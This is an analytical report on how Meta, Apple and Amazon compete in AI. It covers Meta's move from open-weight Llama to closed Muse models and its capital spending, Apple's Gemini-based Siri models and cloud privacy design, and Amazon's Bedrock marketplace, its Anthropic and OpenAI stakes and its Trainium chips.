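Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave another reason in an open letter in July 2024. He wrote that Meta needed access to the best technology without "locking into a competitor’s closed ecosystem where they can restrict what we build" (quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*). He had Apple in mind. In the letter, which Gruber (2024) also quotes, he complained about how Apple taxes developers and about its arbitrary rules.

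Meta's apps reach most of their users through phones whose software Apple or Google controls. According to AppleInsider, Zuckerberg says Apple blocked Facebook's early plans for a mobile platform by telling the company it couldn't have "a platform within a platform". In 2021 Apple began letting iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, which made ads harder to target. Meta put the cost at about $10 billion for 2022 alone (Wallace, 2026, *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*). Some of the friction was Meta's own fault. In 2019 Apple shut down a Facebook app that paid people, including teenagers, for sweeping access to the data on their phones.

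The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports a simpler explanation from doubters, that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the market with a free product. Both explanations can be true, since a company with no model sales to lose gives up little by making models free.

The strategy worked quite well for a while, and many outside developers built on Llama. But Meta's competitors earned more from AI by selling access to their models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

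### From Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Zuckerberg that one version, Maverick, ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, which is based on blind comparisons. Small closed models such as OpenAI's o4-mini also seemed to beat it on major benchmarks. Zuckerberg replied that it had been a very good year for open source overall, which was true partly because of DeepSeek.

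In June 2025 Meta made a deal worth about $14 billion with Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg had felt Meta "fading in the AI race", according to the description of the podcast episode *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. Wang now runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, which rebuilt the company's models from scratch. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of very capable AI (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

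Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. It began selling API access in July with version 1.1. Zuckerberg described these as early steps on a "scaling ladder", in which the lab tests its methods on smaller models before training larger ones.

| Model | Release | Access | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Free weights | Briefly level with the best closed model |
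| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Free weights | 35th on Chatbot Arena |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Paid API | Good for its price, but well below the strongest |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Strongest version in limited preview | Third on Artificial Analysis' index |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | Subscribers to Meta's coding agent | Two points behind the leader on the same index |

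Only two models, both Claude models, placed ahead of Meta's in the September ranking, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62*. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on its first tests, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Meta had recovered from 35th place to almost level with the leaders in 18 months.

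Two weeks later it looked less complete, when Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places on the new version of Artificial Analysis' index, which uses mostly private tests. Google's best model came sixth with 50 points, so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50, at least eight points behind Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder Full did lead one of the nine tests, a set of office tasks called GDP.pdf.

Meta had expected doubts about whether its scores would carry over to new work. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares performance on the kinds of tasks Meta targeted in post-training with performance on tasks it didn't. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. That is a good reason for Meta to train larger models. But the comparison is with Meta's own earlier model, and the new index suggests that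 Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do even better on unfamiliar tasks.

API customers can't buy Muse Wonder Full. The ordinary Muse Wonder scores 44 and costs $6.95 per task on the new index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 and costs $1.27. Customers have little reason to pay more than five times as much for a lower-scoring model unless Meta's suits their work unusually well.

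Meta is much more competitive among cheap models. Muse Ember, released in November, scores 36 at $0.14 per task, while Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.41 per task for the same score. The two have the same list prices for new input and output, but Ember uses about a third as many output tokens, and Meta charges 60% less for input the model has already processed. Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21% of the questions on a test of facts correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64%. For an assistant that handles billions of short requests, a low price may well matter more than a few extra points on an index.

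### What Meta still publishes

Meta still releases open-weight models. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer with one graphics card, Reuters reported. Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark. Meta also promised that within a few weeks it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). By November Artificial Analysis was testing a model called Muse Spark Open, so Meta has probably kept that promise.

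Meta wouldn't say at launch whether it would ever publish the weights of Muse Wonder, one of its best models, although Wang insisted that the company was "still committed to open source" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

Zuckerberg says he kept models closed for a period because he didn't want the extra work of making them suitable for everyone to slow down a new lab. A model that only Meta uses can be very strong in some areas and weak in others, he explains, but a model for everyone has to be good all round. He also argues that open weights needn't hurt Meta's API business, because somebody still has to run the models efficiently.

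The free-model strategy has also lost some of its purpose. Chinese developers now publish strong models whether or not Meta does, so the models that complement Meta's business get cheaper without Meta paying to train them. Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked on the July earnings call whether this meant Meta no longer needed a frontier model of its own.

Zuckerberg said no, first because open models were weaker than frontier models. That reason is weaker now when open models are compared with Meta's own, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores slightly higher on the new index than the Muse Wonder that Meta sells. His second reason was that Meta couldn't count on other companies to keep publishing models, or on governments to keep allowing their use. This is more convincing, because American agencies have accused the main suppliers of copying American models.

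He called the alternative "sovereignty" over Meta's own models. Apple's tracking change cost Meta about $10 billion in a year, and Meta's capital expenditure for 2026 is about fourteen times that. A hostile model supplier might do more damage than Apple did, particularly if people come to use Meta's apps mainly through an AI agent. But Meta could limit that risk much more cheaply by using several suppliers and keeping a decent model of its own in reserve, so its frontier models also have to bring in money to justify the larger expense.

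### What Meta spends

In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta decided at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen the new models. Wang called this the opposite of "Lean Startup", the practice of testing an idea cheaply before investing much in it. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

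Meta's accounts make Li's warning easy to understand. The second-quarter figures below come from Meta's call, and the others come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash the business generates minus capital expenditure, so adding the two rows gives the cash generated.

| Billions of dollars | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
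|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Cash generated by the business | 30.0 | 31.9 | 32.8 |

Over a year, Meta's quarterly cash from operations rose by $2.8 billion, while its quarterly capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion. Meta now expects capital expenditure of between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, almost twice as much as in 2025.

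Meta can afford this spending for some time. At the end of June it had $90.3 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt. But it has begun to look for money elsewhere. BlackRock, the investment company, is joining it in a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, and Meta plans to move funds out of its virtual reality business and create a new class of shares. It also faces large legal bills. It has agreed to pay American states about $18 billion over ten years in a settlement over young people's safety, and is appealing against a $25 billion privacy penalty.

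None of these figures isolates what Meta spends to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Capital expenditure covers the servers that select posts and advertisements for 3.6 billion daily users and those that train and run Muse. Zuckerberg says a "substantial amount" of computing goes to training models "to be a leading lab", but Meta doesn't publish the share.

Zuckerberg's figures give a rough upper limit on the cost of training one model. He says a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI estimates the operating cost at only $0.9 billion a year, so his figure probably includes the cost of chips wearing out or becoming obsolete. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, which is about one gigawatt. If the training run had used the whole site for three months, it would have cost about $3.75 billion, less than 3% of Meta's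 capital expenditure for the year.

Experiments and unreleased models could multiply that several times, and staff are expensive too. Meta's expenses grew by 55% in the second quarter, and it named pay for AI researchers as one of the main reasons. But Meta would still have a very large computing bill if it stopped trying to lead.

### Better advertising without a frontier model

Meta's strongest evidence that AI pays comes from its existing business. Advertising revenue grew 27% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Meta showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each, and it attributes part of the price increase to better results for advertisers.

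Meta credits several systems together, including GEM, which ranks ads, with an 8.3% increase in clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% increase in conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want). In early trials, language models that infer users' preferences raised one kind of conversion on Instagram by 1%. The largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, increased visits to the app by 0.15%.

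Even one percent of Meta's advertising revenue is about $2.4 billion a year, enough to pay for a large training run.

But hardly any of these gains can have come from a frontier model. GEM is a specialised system that learns from what people do on Meta's apps, so better physics knowledge or coding ability wouldn't improve it much. Instagram does use a language model to identify the topic and tone of every public Reel and feed post, but a cheap model can do that easily. Meta only began using Muse for such tasks in the second quarter, and described the results as early. Most of the year's growth therefore came while its general-purpose models were clearly behind.

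Li drew nearly the same distinction on the call, saying that Meta's reach should let it offer useful AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", but that having frontier models would open up new markets.

The core business could pay for much of the computing without those markets. If the equipment and buildings Meta buys for $140 billion last five years on average, they cost $28 billion a year. Meta's quarterly revenue rose by $13.3 billion in a year, or $53 billion at an annual rate, so AI would cover that cost if it caused slightly more than half of the growth. Nobody outside Meta knows the share, and running the equipment costs extra. Quarterly expenses rose even more than revenue, by $14.9 billion, although $3.6 billion of the quarter's expenses were legal charges and severance pay.

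Meta's next recommendation systems may need more of this computing. Meta has started to train a large model continuously on recommendation data and found that the model's predictions improve steadily with scale. If the improvement continues, more chips could be a good investment even if Muse never catches up with Claude.

### Agents and sales to other companies

The new markets Li mentioned are mainly agents and paid access to models. Business agents, which answer customers' questions on WhatsApp and Messenger, are the furthest along. More than a million businesses were using them each week by July. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp than in the same month a year earlier, and said the agent completed 85% of conversations without human help. The increase in bookings is weak evidence of the agent's effect, because bookings through WhatsApp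 might have grown anyway. The completion rate is more useful, but car rental customers make fairly predictable requests, so a mid-range model may be good enough.

Meta plans to charge for some agents only when they get results, as it does with advertisements. A more reliable model would then earn more from the same number of conversations, which would give Meta a stronger reason to spend money improving its models than a flat subscription would.

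A personal agent's work is harder. It may have to remember a user's plans for months, operate unfamiliar websites and decide when to ask before spending money. Zuckerberg argues that Meta needs its own model for this because labs train their models for different mixes of skills. For instance, Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, depends heavily on understanding images, a skill that matters less to a lab that concentrates on programming.

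Zuckerberg's favourite example is a martial arts coach. Cameras in his gym watch him fight, and Muse reviews the video and gives him advice during the one-minute break between rounds. He uses this demanding task to judge how good the product is. But he had built such a coach before Muse worked, using OpenClaw, an agent program from outside Meta. Meta's model may do the job faster or more cheaply, but it wasn't necessary for a first version.

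Most people won't use the strongest model. Subscribers will get Muse Wonder first, and Meta plans to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else. If those models are much better because they learn from a strong one, the investment in Muse Wonder benefits all of Meta's users. Ember may be an early sign of this, although Meta hasn't explained how it trained that model.

A successful personal agent could also hurt Meta's advertising business, which funds it. If Muse chooses and buys a pair of shoes for a user, that user may never see the shoe ads Meta would have shown. Meta could charge the shop a commission instead, but users might then wonder whose interests the agent was serving.

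Outside sales are still small. Meta's "other" revenue from its apps reached $1 billion in the second quarter, less than 2% of the total, and came mostly from paid messages on WhatsApp and from subscriptions. The API opened only in July, and Muse Wonder's high cost per task won't help API sales grow. Ember is more likely to attract customers who mainly want a low price.

Meta is also spending more on other companies' AI. It named "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons its expenses rose in the second quarter, but didn't give an amount. Meta didn't say what it used the tokens for, though its engineers' coding agents are a likely use. Zuckerberg said Meta was building coding and productivity tools partly for its own needs, so replacing those purchases could be one of the more certain returns from its own models. The payments show that Meta doesn't yet have the independence he wants.

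### Investors' doubts and the spare computing

Investors have reacted to results more than to the strategy. Meta's shares fell in October 2025 after it forecast much higher costs for 2026, according to The Independent's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). A year later the shares rose by more than 5% after strong sales, even though free cash flow had turned negative.

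The doubts remain, though. On the July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked which of the new products would be the first to show a measurable and material return. Zuckerberg didn't name one, but said he expected meaningful growth in all of them.

Meta's main reassurance is that it can sell computing capacity it doesn't need. Zuckerberg said other companies were offering "a significant premium" over what Meta had paid for the capacity, and Meta is building a cloud business to sell it. He would rather use it for Meta's own AI products, which he expects to have higher margins. JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked why Meta was considering sales while also renting capacity from others. Zuckerberg replied that nobody has enough computing to meet all the demand.

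That shortage makes resale attractive now, but resale would protect Meta poorly if the whole industry has built too much. Suppose Meta buys capacity for $10 billion. While computing is scarce, it might resell that capacity for $12 billion. If AI products then disappoint, Meta will have more to sell, but so will its competitors, and the price could fall to $5 billion. Resale protects Meta much better if only its own models fail and other companies still want the chips.

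Li described a better safeguard for 2028 onward. Meta is securing land, power and buildings now but plans to decide later whether to buy the chips and other equipment, which make up most of a data centre's cost. It can therefore postpone most of the spending until it knows whether people want its agents. It has less choice in 2026 and 2027 because it is trying to build as much capacity as it can.

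## Apple: renting Google's model for Siri

Meta is spending heavily on frontier models partly so that no supplier can restrict it the way Apple did. Apple itself has accepted that kind of dependence, even though it designs its own chips and operating systems and usually wants to control every important part of its products. The new version of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, runs on models that Apple built with Google, which also makes Android, the iPhone's main competitor.

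### Why Apple looked outside

Apple announced a more capable Siri in June 2024. A year later, it said the update would be late because the system didn't meet its quality standards (*Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*). By then Apple had already advertised the new AI features with the iPhone 16, and some customers filed a class action because the features weren't available at launch (Kahn and Nolan, 2026, *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*).

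In Apple's own tests in June 2026, the first models it had built with Google's help beat those it had released in 2025. Human graders preferred the new server model's answer on 64.7% of prompts and the old one's on 8.7%, and had no preference on the rest. Excluding ties, the new server model won 88% of the time, and the new version of the small model that runs on the phone won 66%. A year of ordinary progress would explain part of both results, but the difference between them suggests that Apple was furthest behind in large models.

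By July 2025 Apple was evaluating models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as replacements for its own. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, said on an earnings call in January 2026 that Apple had chosen Google because its technology would provide "the most capable foundation", MacRumors reported. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead on Epoch AI's index had lasted only about three weeks, and such a short lead is a poor reason to sign a contract for several years.

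Google's cloud may have mattered more. Kahn and Nolan quote Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at Cambridge and suspects that Google could offer privacy and intellectual property guarantees that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't match, because it owns the data centres.

OpenAI may not have wanted to supply Siri's model anyway. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had made "a conscious decision" not to provide Apple with a custom model and to focus on building its own AI device. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* notes that this doesn't prove Apple ever offered OpenAI a contract.

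### The reported terms

Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The Financial Times reported that the deal is a cloud-computing contract that could bring Google several billion dollars over time, which is consistent with Bloomberg's figure.

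Google and Apple confirmed the collaboration in a joint statement on 12 January (Google, 2026). They called it "multi-year" but gave no price or model size. Some later accounts, including State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple*, say Apple confirmed the price, but the statement doesn't mention one.

Most companies that rent a model send requests to the same model as other customers. Apple's deal is closer to a paid licence for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, told reporters in June that the company had refined four of its five new models with outputs from Google's frontier models, and that the fifth was similar in quality to Google's (MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026)). American agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation without permission.

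It isn't clear how much of Gemini is inside Apple's models. The joint statement said they would be "based on" Gemini. In June Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, said Apple uses none of the models Google offers its own customers. Both statements can be true if Google supplied a special version. In its June descriptions of the models, Apple said all five started from a common foundation, but not whether that foundation was a Gemini model.

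### Which model runs where, and what Google can see

| Model | Where it runs | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | The device | Basic text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion) | Apple's most capable devices | Siri's new voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Requests too hard for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Making and editing images |
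| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Agents' work, complex reasoning |

The System Orchestrator, a program on the device, chooses a model for each request based on the request's difficulty and how much personal information it needs. For questions about current events, Siri uses Apple's World Knowledge Service rather than Google Search.

Apple's researchers designed Core Advanced to work within a phone's limited memory. A model normally has to fit into working memory. If each parameter took four bits, 20 billion parameters would need 10 gigabytes, more than most phones could spare. Apple keeps the model in flash storage, where a phone also keeps photos, and loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that a request needs, which would take 0.5 to 2 gigabytes. Flash is too slow to load different "experts" for every token, as models like Kimi K3 would require, so Core Advanced picks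 one set of experts for the whole prompt and changes it only occasionally while answering. In October, Simon (2026) traced which files a Mac reads while the model runs and described the same design in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*.

Requests that leave the device go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers designed to answer requests without storing them. Until 2026 these servers were only in Apple's data centres and used only Apple's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company protects requests in Google's data centres. The Nvidia and Intel chips there protect data even while processing it. An iPhone sends requests only to servers verified to be running software Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system and requires proof from two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components.

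If Apple's protections work, Google can presumably see how much computing Apple uses, but not what people ask Siri. Apple introduced the protections gradually over the summer of 2026 and promised to publish the software and let outside researchers test live servers.

### Forty cents a device

John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, said in November 2026 that people were using more than 2.5 billion Apple devices (AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026)). The reported $1 billion a year comes to about 40 cents per device. Many of those devices are too old for the new features. If only one in five used them, Apple would pay about $2 a year for each device that did.

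Google reportedly pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on its devices, so 18 days of that income would pay for a year of Gemini. The next table divides other companies' spending by the number of Apple devices in the same way.

| | Billions of dollars a year | Per Apple device |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment to Google for Gemini (reported) | 1 | $0.40 |
| Google's payment to Apple for search (reported) | 20 | $8 |
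| Anthropic's computing for research and training, 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 4.1 | $1.64 |
| Meta's capital expenditure, 2026 (company forecast) | 135–145 | $54–58 |
| Largest cloud companies' capital expenditure, 2026 (Epoch AI's projection) | 770 | $308 |

Anthropic's 2025 bill is the fairest comparison, because the capital expenditure covers much more than developing models. Even by that measure, developing a frontier model would have cost Apple at least four times as much as the Gemini deal, excluding salaries and with no guarantee of success. Apple could have afforded it. Apple (2026) reported that the company generated $28 billion in cash from its operations in the September quarter and returned the same amount to shareholders.

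The reported fee may not cover all the computing that Siri needs. At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6.1 Sol, 40 cents buys 40,000 output tokens, or about 80 words a day for a year. Apple surely pays less per token, but it still has a strong reason to answer as many requests as possible on the device, where the customer pays for the chip and the electricity.

Apple also limits daily use of the cloud models. Subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage plan, get a higher limit, according to Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026), so heavy users help pay for the servers. For everyone else, Apple treats Siri as part of the device and counts some of the purchase price as revenue over the device's life, as it already does for Maps.

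Apple's investors worry much more about the cost of memory chips than about the cost of Gemini. One percentage point of gross margin on the September quarter's revenue of $114.5 billion is about $1.1 billion, which is more than Apple pays Google for Gemini in a year. Apple expects its margin to fall by another two or three points in the December quarter, mostly because memory has become so expensive.

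The largest cost of a better Siri might be lost payments from Google. If people ask Siri things they used to look up on Google, the search agreement between the two companies becomes less valuable to Google. A 5% cut in what Google pays under that agreement would cost Apple as much as the whole Gemini contract.

### What Apple has released

According to early reports, a first version of the new Siri was due in spring 2026. Apple released it to the public on 14 September as part of iOS 27, the new iPhone software (AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026)). Siri AI, as Apple calls it, can act inside apps, search a user's messages and files, and take account of what is on the screen. Apple is also bringing it to older Apple TV boxes. Siri AI isn't available in the EU, according to Pritchard's *Gemini-Powered Siri* (2026).

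Reviewers who tried test versions in July were fairly positive. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was satisfied after a month of use, while Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called it practical but plain. Apple's tests from June compare its models only with one another, so they don't show whether Siri has caught up with ChatGPT or Google's assistant.

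Not everyone wants Apple's AI features. Apple removed the single switch that turned them off on the Mac, and in October MacRumors reported on a free tool that deletes the models and frees more than 12 gigabytes of storage.

### Distribution instead of a lead

Apple's sales are the best evidence that it could wait without serious harm to its business. Its fiscal year ended on 26 September, 12 days after the new Siri came out, so Apple sold nearly all of that year's iPhones with the old one. Revenue still reached a record $479 billion, and iPhone sales grew by roughly 20% in every quarter. Higher prices account for some of the growth, but customers clearly weren't leaving because of a weak assistant.

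iPhone owners had little reason to leave Apple, since they can install ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as an app if they want a better assistant. A company that sells only models loses revenue when customers prefer another model, but Apple has already sold the phone and may even earn a commission if the customer subscribes to a competitor's assistant through its App Store. Control of the device can therefore substitute for a leading model, at least as long as people use AI mainly through phones.

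Renting also gives Apple bargaining power. Every lab would like to be the default on more than a billion iPhones, and Apple's agreement with Google isn't exclusive. Apple has changed its main partner once before, from OpenAI to Google. It kept ChatGPT as an option, and users can switch between Siri and ChatGPT in the new Siri app (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

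Some of Apple's technical choices should make it easier to change models again. It controls the interface, the orchestrator and the index of personal data, so it could replace the model behind them without making users learn anything new. Apple and Google were discussing early in 2026 whether to run Siri's chatbot on Google's TPUs, 9to5Mac reported, but Apple chose Nvidia chips, which other large clouds also offer. Apple would still have to rebuild its privacy protections in another company's data centres and retrain or replace models that learned from Gemini. That would probably take many months, much longer than an ordinary API customer needs to switch.

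### What Apple risks

Kahn and Nolan consider two precedents. Apple bought important chips from partners, learned from them, and later designed its own. It has also relied on Google for search for years and never built its own search engine, and its growth hasn't suffered.

The search deal is a less reassuring precedent than it seems, because the money flows the other way. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine and would lose customers if Apple removed it. Apple pays Google for Gemini, and would be left with the worse product if Google withdrew. Google also decides when its own phones get new Gemini features, so it could meet its contract with Apple and still keep its best ideas for Android.

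A supplier can also refuse to sell, as OpenAI reportedly did. OpenAI plans to compete with the iPhone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described Apple as its main long-term rival, and Jony Ive, who led the iPhone's design, is helping it develop a device. If such a device replaced the phone for many people, Apple would lose the distribution that makes renting cheap, just when suppliers had the least reason to help it. Apple could then run open-weight models on its own servers, but the best of these are about six months behind the frontier.

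Apple spent most of the years of delay trying to use its own models, so renting doesn't explain the delay. A company that neither has a leading model nor arranges a good supplier early risks a similar delay. Microsoft had a frontier model in its products while it built up its own research, whereas Apple promised features first and looked for a supplier when it couldn't deliver them.

It also learns less from its users than other developers can. Apple said in June that it doesn't train its models on people's personal data or their conversations with Siri, so a question that Siri answers badly doesn't automatically become an example for the next version. This results more from Apple's privacy rules than from renting, and the same rules keep Google from learning from Siri's users. Apple seems to want more data, though. An October test version of its television software has a setting that lets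 people share their text and voice requests to improve Siri and the models behind it.

### Whether Apple still develops its own models

Apple still designs the architectures of the models in the table, trains them, and fits four of them to its own chips. But it hasn't publicly described a frontier model developed without Google. In 2024, the State of AI Report predicted that Apple's research would speed up the development of AI that runs on personal devices. It later concluded that it had mistaken Apple's good papers for evidence that the company could ship a good assistant.

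Apple's leaders may disagree about what to do next. AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) relays a report of continuing arguments inside the company, although Apple's strategy has changed little in almost a decade.

Apple's interest in small models is easier to see. In July it was reportedly talking to PrismML, a startup that says it has fitted a very large language model onto an iPhone (Chawake, 2026, *Apple talking to startup that could cram GPT-class AI into iPhone*). If a phone could do the work Cloud Pro does today, Apple would no longer need Google's servers for that work. It would still need another company's strong large model to distill from, unless it had trained its own by then.

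## Amazon: selling many companies' models

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells models from many developers and lets customers choose among them, whereas Apple picked one main supplier for Siri. Amazon also trains its own models, called Nova, but most of its AI spending goes into data centres and chips. It owns shares in leading labs as well.

### One account, many models

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud marketplace for models. A company that already keeps its data and software on AWS can use Claude, GPT-6 or Kimi K3 through its existing account. Its administrators control in one place which employees and programs may use which model, and all the charges appear on the AWS bill. The company can try a different model without a new security review of the cloud.

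In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) lists the models it had recently added, including four general-purpose models from OpenAI, four Claude models, Moonshot's K3, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Amazon could add OpenAI's newest models because Microsoft had lost its exclusive rights in April.

A customer who gets a single bill may still have more than one contract. Anthropic makes its own contracts with customers who come through a cloud and pays the cloud a fee, according to prospectus passages quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic therefore knows who its customers are and could later sell to them directly.

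Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects customers to stay because of their data. He told investors in July 2025 that people would want to run AI "close to where their other applications are running" (Fortune, 2025), and that more of those applications were on AWS than anywhere else.

### Where Amazon earns

In 2025, Amazon and Google received about 16 cents in fees for each dollar of Anthropic's sales through their clouds, according to a Reuters calculation reported in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026). At that rate, if a bank spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon receives about $16.

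Anthropic also spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If Amazon supplied a third of that computing, it would get another $18. The bank probably also pays AWS to store the documents Claude reads and to run the software around Claude.

For AWS as a whole, computing matters much more than fees on model sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Fees of 16% on those sales would be about $1.3 billion, shared among three clouds, while AWS alone had revenue of about $80 billion in the same six months.

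Amazon also offers tools for building agents. Some are free, such as Strands, a program that manages an agent's steps. Amazon reports that Strands cuts the cost of agent tasks by 32% compared with similar programs using the same models. Strands can run on other companies' computers, so Amazon earns from it only if developers run their agents on AWS.

### The stake in Anthropic

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through notes that convert into shares. It bought another $10 billion of non-voting shares in the second quarter of 2026. A further $15 billion is available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these milestones are blacked out in the published agreements.

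In return, Amazon got a customer as well as shares. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, or about 6% of AWS's current annualised revenue.

Amazon's remaining notes convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 and $5.05 each, far below the $70 to $78 price range Anthropic set for its November share sale. At $78, Amazon's whole position would be worth $271.8 billion, 15 times the $18 billion it invested, according to figures collected by Ehsan (2026) in *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall*.

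凤凰网's *Anthropic最新招股文件* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of the company after the sale, or 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes. This seems to conflict with the 12% cap on Amazon's ownership in the two companies' agreements. The most likely explanation is that the cap is calculated from a total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, which makes the same holding a smaller percentage. Amazon can also waive the cap.

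The value is less certain than it appears from these figures. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the two companies' accounts for the end of September and found that Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Amazon also can't sell everything at once, because many existing shareholders had to agree not to sell for up to six months or a year after the listing.

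### OpenAI, Trainium and Nova

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion when certain conditions were met. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on AWS over eight years. According to Amazon's first-quarter results, OpenAI also promised to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027.

This protects Amazon if OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, but some of the money Amazon invests comes back to it as revenue. If Amazon invests $15 billion and OpenAI spends it on AWS, AWS reports $15 billion of revenue. Amazon doesn't record the investment as an expense, so its cloud business looks more profitable. But Amazon as a whole gets back only its own cash, minus the cost of running the data centres, and gains shares in OpenAI.

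Trainium protects Amazon against Nvidia's high margins. By the first quarter of 2026, customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium and had reserved nearly all of the current generation, Trainium3, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The next generation is due in 2027. Amazon also plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of that year, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026).

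Much of this demand comes from the labs that Amazon invests in. Anthropic has arranged to use up to five gigawatts of Trainium, more than twice OpenAI's amount. A successful chip could still earn money if a different lab took the lead, as long as that lab was willing to adapt its software to Trainium.

Nova is the weakest of Amazon's hedges. Jassy called it the second most popular model on Bedrock, according to TipRanks, but apparently in mid-2025, before OpenAI's main models were available there. Amazon doesn't publish Nova's sales. No Nova model was among the six highest scorers on Artificial Analysis' index in October 2026, and none appears in Amazon's list of models added to Bedrock in the third quarter.

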